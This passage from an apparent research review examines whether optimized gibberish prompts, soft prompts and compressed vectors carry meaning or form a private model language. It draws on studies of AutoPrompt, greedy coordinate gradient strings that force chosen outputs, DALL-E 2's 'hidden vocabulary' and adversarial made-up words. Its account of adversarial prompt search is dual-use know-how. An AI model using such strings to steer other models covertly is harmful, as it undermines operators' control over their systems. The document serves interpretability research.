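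AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random model, probably because searching over tokens is harder there. On the trained BERT, however, its strings could also supply an answer. For six kinds of fact, the string made BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One was the professions string described earlier, which contains "politicians" and made BERT answer "politician" for nearly everyone. It scored 13.6%, about what always answering "politician" would score, so it drew out little or nothing about individual people.

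These strings seem to work through associations that BERT already has. The string for positions people have held ends in "consecrated" and made BERT answer "bishop" every time. Even in a readable prompt, adding "a" to the end of "has the position of" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%. The evidence view explains both cases well, because the added words make "bishop" a likely next word. The random BERT, by contrast, had no such associations for the soft prompts to use.

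To estimate how much the prompts drew out, Zhong and colleagues separated the facts that a model could learn to predict from the training examples alone. They counted a fact as predictable if the simple classifier got it right, or if BERT did after fine-tuning from random weights or random embeddings:

| Prompt | Accuracy on predictable facts | Accuracy on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
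| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Soft prompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The soft prompts beat the hand-written ones by 34 points on the facts that could be predicted from the training examples and by 9 on the rest. They probably drew out some knowledge that the hand-written prompts missed, but much of their advantage came from information in those examples. Even the 9-point lead may come partly from the examples, because better methods might predict some of the remaining facts from them too.

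A prompt may also get little more than constant answers from an untrained language model on such tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a GPT-2 with random weights and trained prefixes did barely better than always giving the most common label.

### More than a thousand tokens in one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much information a prompt can give a model. For each text, they placed a separate vector before it and trained that vector until the frozen model predicted the text's tokens with at least 99% accuracy.

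A vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each can store 32,768 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so the vector could in principle store about 1,930 tokens. A Llama model with vectors of this size managed 512 tokens. These are the results for the larger Llama 3.1 8B:

| Text | Longest text reconstructed | Average information from the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Published books | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits |
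| Fan fiction published after the model's training | 1,568 tokens | 4,769 bits |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits |

The last column shows how many fewer bits are needed to specify the text once the model has the vector. The drop was nearly the same for all three kinds of text. A vector can hold more tokens of ordinary prose because the model can already predict much of it, so the vector has to supply fewer bits per token. The model can't have learned the new stories or the random sequences in training, so the vector must have contained what was specific to them. That is much more information than the vector would need to select a familiar task.

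Kuratov and colleagues gave the model the correct earlier tokens at every step, so their accuracy figures need careful interpretation. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that when the model generated the text on its own, an error in the first one or two tokens often ruined everything after it. With vectors that each encoded 1,568 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 99.96% accuracy when given the correct earlier tokens and 40% when it generated the text itself. Tarasov and colleagues then trained each vector on a gradually longer text and accepted only perfect results. The model could generate an average of 1,438 tokens exactly, which confirms that the vectors have a large capacity.

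But the vectors made the model worse at other tasks. In a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings to a passage, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.9% with the passage alone. Putting a vector for the same passage in front of it lowered the score to 40.8%, even though the model still had the full text. In a test where the model had to write its answers, a trained vector cut accuracy to almost zero, while a random vector made little difference.

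Tarasov and colleagues traced the damage by blocking attention to the vector in some layers. When they blocked it in the first several layers, accuracy on the endings returned to normal, but the model could no longer reconstruct the text. Attention to the vector in those layers therefore both enabled the reconstruction and disrupted other tasks. Training optimized the vector only to make the model reproduce the passage, so the vector may have worked more by forcing the model to recite than by giving it a passage it could use to answer questions.

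Very different vectors can also store the same text. Two that reproduced it equally well could be far apart and nearly at right angles, even when their training runs started from the same point and differed only in step size.

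## Are gibberish prompts messages in a language of the model's own?

Trained vectors that are far apart can store the same text, so they are not much like words, which have fairly fixed meanings. But gibberish prompts consist of real tokens, and some researchers have suggested that they form a language, or at least a vocabulary, that models can interpret and people can't.

### What would count as a language?

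A string can have a reliable effect without belonging to a language. A password opens an account, but its characters mean nothing on their own, and changing any of them makes it useless. Five tests can help to tell a word from a password:

| Test | What a language would show | Example from English |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Parts keep their meaning in new contexts | "Bird" means much the same in a poem and a textbook |
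| Combination | The meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement | "Birds eat bugs" and "bugs eat birds" differ |
| Sharing | Others who know the language understand it | Two English speakers who have never met can talk |
| Translation | Speakers can translate both into it and out of it | "Bird" becomes "oiseau", and "oiseau" becomes "bird" |
| Production | Its users produce it to convey something | A person says "bird" to point one out |

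English doesn't pass these tests perfectly. "Bank" has several meanings, and nobody could work out the meaning of "kick the bucket" from its words. Gibberish could also pass to some degree. The tests also require a comparison with random strings, because a model responds to any input and a few random strings will seem meaningful by luck.

### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

The best-known claim of this kind concerns DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that was poor at drawing legible text. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked it for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then used the garbled subtitles as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced images of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced images of birds. Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers might have been talking about birds that interfered with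 their vegetables.

The bird string was fairly stable. In prompts for different styles of picture, it kept producing things that fly, though sometimes insects instead of birds. A longer string, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", was less reliable. About half of its images showed bugs or pests, and most of the rest showed other animals.

To test how the two strings combine, Daras and Dimakis joined them with the English word "eating". Some of the images showed birds eating bugs, but a picture that contains both is likely to show that anyway. A better test would have been to swap the strings and ask for bugs eating birds. DALL-E 2 might have failed that test even in plain English, though, since the AI researcher Joscha Bach (2022) noted that it could not reliably represent relations between things.

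Bach accepted that the bird string works but called its connection to the model's own writing spurious. In this account, DALL-E 2 pieces letters together badly and produces different "secret words" each time. A random string can still correspond to a consistent region of the model's embedding space and so produce a consistent kind of picture. If this is right, the garbled subtitles fail the production test, because the model did not write them to convey anything.

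*Reading tea leaves*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, reports informal tests, including the random-string comparison that Daras and Dimakis lacked. The string "wltlttf", from an old program for naming paint colors, produced sharp pictures of pinecones, sandwiches, baby birds and sushi. So a clear picture doesn't show that a string is a hidden word, although these pictures had no common subject, unlike Daras and Dimakis's pictures of birds. Some of the words DALL-E 2 wrote in its pictures did no better. "Callmas", which labelled a pigeon in a drawing of common mammals, produced mostly snails and pinecones. "Crammmuts", from a picture of marshmallow cereal, produced only food. The blogger guessed that DALL-E 2's writing was not random, but that some of it matched the request only because the two shared letters.

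Daras and Dimakis acknowledge that their method often failed and that finding reliable strings took a lot of experimentation, but they do not report how many strings they tried. As with the best of 160 random strings, a string selected from many attempts can seem meaningful by chance.

Millière (2022) suggests in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" may work partly as a badly misspelled scientific name, because it contains the initial tokens of Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families (swifts and weavers). The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* also notes the resemblance to Apodidae, and adds that DALL-E 2 cannot reject a prompt and produces an image for any text.

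If pieces of real names can produce this effect, it should be possible to build such words on purpose. Millière combined parts of the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for "birds" into "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds. Some of these made-up words also worked on DALL-E mini, a separate model with a different design and training data:

| Made-up word | Built from words for | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
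|---|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | Butterfly | Butterflies | Butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | Butterfly | Butterflies | Mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | Birds | Birds | Houses |

The houses looked French, as does the word. A made-up word can work through a general resemblance alone, even if it contains no pieces of the right word. For example, the invented place name "Woldenbüchel" produced pictures of German or Austrian villages. Millière also put the made-up words into English sentences, such as one about a lizard eating a butterfly, with some success.

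These words are about as unreadable as the bird string, but their effect comes from human languages. Millière presents sample images rather than counts, and suggests the Latin names only as a possible, partial cause. A direct test would keep the shared tokens of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" and change the rest.

Even the explanation Daras and Dimakis favor does not require a language. DALL-E 2 uses another network, CLIP, to turn a prompt into vectors, and they suspect that the vector for the bird string happens to be close to the vector for "bird".

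### Trigger words and fragile strings

Cherepanova and Zou asked whether language models understand "their own language that appears gibberish to us". They used greedy coordinate gradient to find 20-token strings that make a model write a chosen sentence. When the targets were sentences from Wikipedia, 66% of the strings produced the exact sentence on a Vicuna model with 7 billion weights, and 40% did on a Llama 2 model of the same size.

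The strings contain words related to the text they elicit or to its source. One that made Llama 2 write that Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis includes "wiki", "Road in" and "Minnesota". Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", and those for news headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". Cherepanova and Zou note that the Wikipedia terms never appeared in the target sentences.

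This is some of the clearest support for the evidence view. "Wiki" indicates that an encyclopedia sentence is likely to follow, even though the word has nothing to do with an avenue in Minneapolis. It also has a stable effect across many strings, as a word in a language should, but its meaning is the ordinary one.

One failed string still led to the right kind of sentence, but with the wrong band. The target sentence described *Moskva* as the second and final studio album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. Given the string, which includes "Mosk", "Russian" and "Studio", Vicuna wrote that *Moskva* was the second and final studio album by a Russian post-hardcore band called Glintshake.

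On average, only about two of a string's 20 tokens came from the target sentence. The number of these tokens was not significantly related to whether the string worked. The count excludes translations and fragments, so it understates how much of the target's content the strings kept.

Cherepanova and Zou also looked for hidden order by measuring conditional entropy, which is how uncertain the next token is once the current one is known. A more regular text has a lower value:

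| Text | Conditional entropy |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 13.35 |
| Searched strings | 13.08 |
| Readable prompts | 12.06 |

By this measure, the searched strings are about a fifth of the way from random tokens to readable prompts. Some of their order may come from the search method, since each search started from a row of exclamation marks and any that remained would make the strings more regular. The readable prompts also seem to have shared the opening "Repeat this sentence:", which would lower their entropy. Order alone doesn't make something a language, since phone numbers and serial codes have it too.

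Most of these strings behave more like passwords than sentences, because changing them usually stops them from working. Removing or replacing one token made over 70% of the successful strings fail, and removing all the punctuation made 97% fail on the Llama 2 models. A person, by contrast, can usually understand a sentence with a missing word. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a string counted as a failure unless the model reproduced the target exactly, and ordinary passages can also lose their exact continuation when one keyword changes.

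Cherepanova and Zou then searched for prompts that would make the models write random tokens, and fewer than 3% of the searches succeeded. Anyone can dictate a meaningless string in English, one symbol at a time. The prompts had 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, enough in principle to specify any target of up to 20 tokens. The failure suggests that gibberish prompts work mainly by making likely text more likely. A better search might have succeeded more often, but this one had no such trouble with ordinary sentences.

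### Garbled text that models can translate

The best evidence for a language comes from Duan and colleagues, whose search looks for garbled texts that models can translate back into the originals. For "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week", it found a string that keeps "stock", "last", "20%" and "GoldMine" among pieces of code and German. Five models that the search had not used could answer many questions about such texts. The two models used in the search offer a comparison:

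| Questions and models | Readable | Garbled by the search | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, two models used in the search | 93% | 90% | 48% |
| Invented facts, five other models | 98% | 80% | 54% |
| Arithmetic, two models used in the search | 74% | 31% | 16% |
| Arithmetic, five other models | 88% | 54% | 27% |

On arithmetic, the other models did better with the garbled text than the two models used in the search. If the text were a private code, it should have worked best for those two. A model's general ability seems to matter more, as it would for a person reading a badly damaged letter. Base models could also use the garbled text. Given eight worked examples in readable English, Llama 3 8B scored 42% on the garbled arithmetic problems and 87% on the readable ones.

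The garbled strings pass the translation test in only one direction, from gibberish to the original text. When asked to translate them, models reproduced the exact original for 56% of the invented facts and 66% of the arithmetic problems. The search had selected strings that the models could translate this way, so success on new questions is better evidence. The models did not write the garbled versions themselves. Producing each one took a long search with access to the models' gradients.

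#### How much of the meaning is in the original words?

Each search began with the words of the original text, and the method worked much worse without them. Duan and colleagues give no figures for this test, but it is the paper's most important test of whether models have a separate language. If models had their own words for "stock" and "week", a search should be able to find them when the English words are unavailable. The poor result suggests that most of the usable content was in English, although the search may also have been too weak to find alternatives.

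The original words can't explain the whole benefit, because the shuffled texts contained all of them and scored much lower. The search must have added something, perhaps clues about which words belong together. But the comparison was between the best of many candidates and a random shuffle. A fairer one would score many shuffles in the same way and keep the best. The benefit also depended on the test format. When the text and the question came in separate turns of a conversation, the lead over shuffled words on arithmetic fell from 27 points to 18.

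Another comparison is weaker than it looks because the shortened prompts can leave out information needed to solve the problem. Duan and colleagues kept the 70% of tokens that most influenced the model and deleted the rest. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3 70B scored 24% with these keywords and 75% with the garbled text. Their example problem describes seven starfish with five arms each and a seastar with 14 arms. The keyword version omits the 14, which the garbled version keeps, so no one could work out the total number of arms from the keywords.

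#### Learning from garbled instructions

Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, with the instructions garbled and the answers left readable. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, these models won between 47% and 52% of the time against the same models trained on readable instructions. This suggests that the models learned from the garbled text as if it were language.

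But a model can learn a lot from the answers alone. These are the average scores on a collection of standard tests:

| Model | Readable instructions | Garbled instructions | Empty instructions | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55.7% | 54.7% | 51.6% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.5% | 60.5% | 58.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0% | 74.8% | 63.1% | 62.7% |

For the two smaller models, training on empty instructions lowered scores by only 2 to 4 points. On the multiple-choice tests, Llama 3 8B even did better after training on empty instructions (57.9%) than on readable ones (54.5%). But the 70-billion-parameter model scored nearly 12 points higher after training on garbled instructions than on empty ones. The garbled instructions must have contained something useful about the answers, though it may have been only keywords. Training on shuffled instructions would have tested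 this, but Duan and colleagues did not include it.

Another experiment suggests that the garbled text has regularities a model can learn. After training on garbled arithmetic problems, models solved 31.8% of new garbled problems on average, compared with 20.6% after training on readable ones. They might have learned something like a vocabulary, or just to ignore code fragments and stray symbols. If they learned a vocabulary, the benefit should mostly disappear on garbled text produced by a different search method.

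### Does transfer show that models share a language?

Many gibberish strings work on models that the search never used. Vicuna's evil twins, for instance, did about as well on Gemini Pro. This could happen because the models were trained on similar text, so it doesn't show that they share a language. If two models have learned that "wiki" appears near encyclopedia sentences, a string with "wiki" in it can work on both.

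The AutoPrompt strings for facts allow a rough check, because the developers of these older models described their training text. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* compares how well strings found on one model work on others. These are some of the results for strings found on the smaller BERT, which learned from Wikipedia and books:

| Tested on | Main training text | BERT's strings | The model's own strings |
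|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT | The same | 47.0% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | The same, plus news and web pages | 37.8% | 44.1% |
| T5-Large | Web pages and Wikipedia | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| GPT-2 medium | Web pages | 14.4% | 18.6% |

Always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would score 26.9%, so not all of these scores are impressive. The strings' scores fell least on the larger BERT, which was trained on the same text. This fits the explanation that shared training text matters, but the two BERT models also share a vocabulary and have nearly the same design, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

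Transfer also depended on direction, whereas strings in a shared language would usually work both ways. BERT's strings scored 32.3% on T5-Large, but T5-Large's strings scored only 20.8% on BERT, less than giving the most common answers would have scored.

Across six search set-ups, those whose strings were closer in meaning to hand-written prompts also had higher accuracy on the model that proposed the tokens (a correlation of over 0.9). This is some evidence against a private language, which should not need to resemble English to work well, but it comes from only six cases. Between 69% and 89% of the words in the strings were real English words. The set-up with the highest share of real words did not transfer noticeably better than BERT alone, so real words are not enough to make a string work on other models.

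To find evidence that models share a private language, researchers would have to test strings without recognizable words on models that have little training text in common. Such models are hard to find because most large models train on text from the same web.

### How do deliberate compressions compare?

Researchers can also compress prompts on purpose, and the results give an idea of what real compressed messages look like. In 2023, Mu and colleagues introduced gist tokens, a few special tokens placed after the instruction. They trained a model so that later tokens could attend to the gist tokens but not to the instruction. To answer correctly, the model had to put the instruction's content into its activations at the gist tokens. This training ensures that the gist tokens contain a usable message, but only that model can use the activations, and their parts have no known separate meanings.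 Gist tokens therefore carry a message but do not count as a language under the five tests.

LLMLingua, a method from Microsoft, instead shortens the text by deleting many of the tokens that a small language model can easily predict. The result reads like a telegram, and another model can often fill in the missing words because they were predictable. The shortened text passes the sharing and translation tests because it is incomplete English, and any model that knows English can help to fill the gaps.

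Many gibberish prompts are more like a telegram than a gist. Tests by Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues showed that they contain keywords that few other tokens can replace, along with fillers that many can. But they aren't always compressed, since the garbled texts of Duan and colleagues, for example, are longer than the originals.

### Do models produce a language of their own?

Except for DALL-E 2's garbled writing, the gibberish in these studies comes from search programs, not from models trying to communicate. The new words in neologism learning are closer to a model's own vocabulary, since a model can explain some of them. But researchers chose what effect each word should have and trained its embedding.

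Models sometimes choose compact ways to write to each other. When they were free to pick a format other than ordinary prose, they used up to 73% fewer tokens and communicated about as well. They could also use formats that other models had devised. These formats pass the production and sharing tests, but they are structured notations that people can read, and they resemble languages programmers had already designed for communication between software agents.

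The prose that models write for people may also be changing, though more gradually. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied nine recent models, including several versions of Claude and GPT-5.6. They counted features that slow human readers down, such as nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and long stacks of nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator"). All nine models used rare word combinations more often than human writers did, and more often gave lifeless subjects verbs that usually describe living things.

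To check whether the subject matter was responsible, they translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which roughly keeps the content but changes the wording. Most of the difficult features became less common. Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so human prose might change in the same way. But the prose of older Llama models changed much less, which suggests that the recent models' style is partly responsible. In the Olmo family, the difference was larger in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, and larger still in the version trained to reason.

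Clark and colleagues propose that training for mathematics and code rewards correct answers in few tokens, whether or not a person can follow them easily. They tested this by training a small Qwen model to turn structured records of events into English sentences, with a reward that penalized length. The model learned to leave out the optional word "that", including in constructions missing from its training, such as "sure (that)". In the runs without a second penalty for drifting from the original model, it chose the shorter form more than 98% of the time. The habit spread to only one of four unrelated constructions.

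This shows that a reward for brevity can change how a model conveys information, even beyond the training examples. It is the best evidence here that models could develop a dialect of their own, although they still wrote in English. Clark and colleagues did not test whether other models understand the dense style better than people do. The style also does not have to become steadily more difficult, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features.

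### Compressed message or pure conditioning?

The idea that gibberish prompts are compressed messages is most convincing if it doesn't include the claim that the model has a private language. In this version, a garbled string contains specific content in damaged English, mixed with German, code and other material from the model's training data. The model recovers the content and can use it for tasks the prompt wasn't optimized for. The correct answers about invented facts support this, because they depend on details such as a 20% price rise.

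The opposing position is that the string only changes the probabilities of certain outputs and gives the model no content it can use for other purposes. The search rewards only that change in probabilities. This position explains why many strings break when one token changes, why "wiki" helps with sentences that never mention it, and why the string about *Moskva* led to the wrong band. It can also explain some of the correct answers about invented facts. If a text contains one company name and the question asks for a company, that name is the likeliest answer whatever the rest of the text means. Tarasov and colleagues' trained vectors are a clear precedent, since they could make a model recite a passage while making it worse at choosing how the passage should end.

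Arithmetic problems are harder for pure conditioning to explain, because the model has to relate several numbers correctly. But the problems were simple, and even shuffled words led to the right answer about a quarter of the time. An experiment to separate the two positions should therefore use texts that contain the same words and differ only in how they are related, such as "The nurse hired the baker" and "The baker hired the nurse". It could work as follows:

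1. Search for a garbled version of each sentence, and reward only the model's ability to restate the original.
2. Ask new questions, such as which of the two people is the employer.
3. Find the part of one string that stands for the nurse, and move it into strings for other sentences.
4. Repeat the search without the original words, their translations or close synonyms.
5. Try the strings on a model with as little training text in common as possible.

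The positions predict different results:

| Test | Private language | Message in damaged English | Pure conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | Right answers | Right answers | Little better than guessing |
| Moving a part | The nurse appears in the new sentence | The same, if the part contains a recognizable word | No consistent effect |
| Banning the original words and their relatives | The search still succeeds | The strings lose most of their content | The model can still restate the sentence |
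| A model with different training text | Works only if that model has learned the same language | Works if the model knows English | Usually fails |

A search could fail to find a private language even if the model had one. Researchers could test the search method by running it with only Finnish tokens on a model that knows Finnish. If it could not find a working Finnish sentence either, its failure to find a private word for "nurse" would be very weak evidence that no such word exists.
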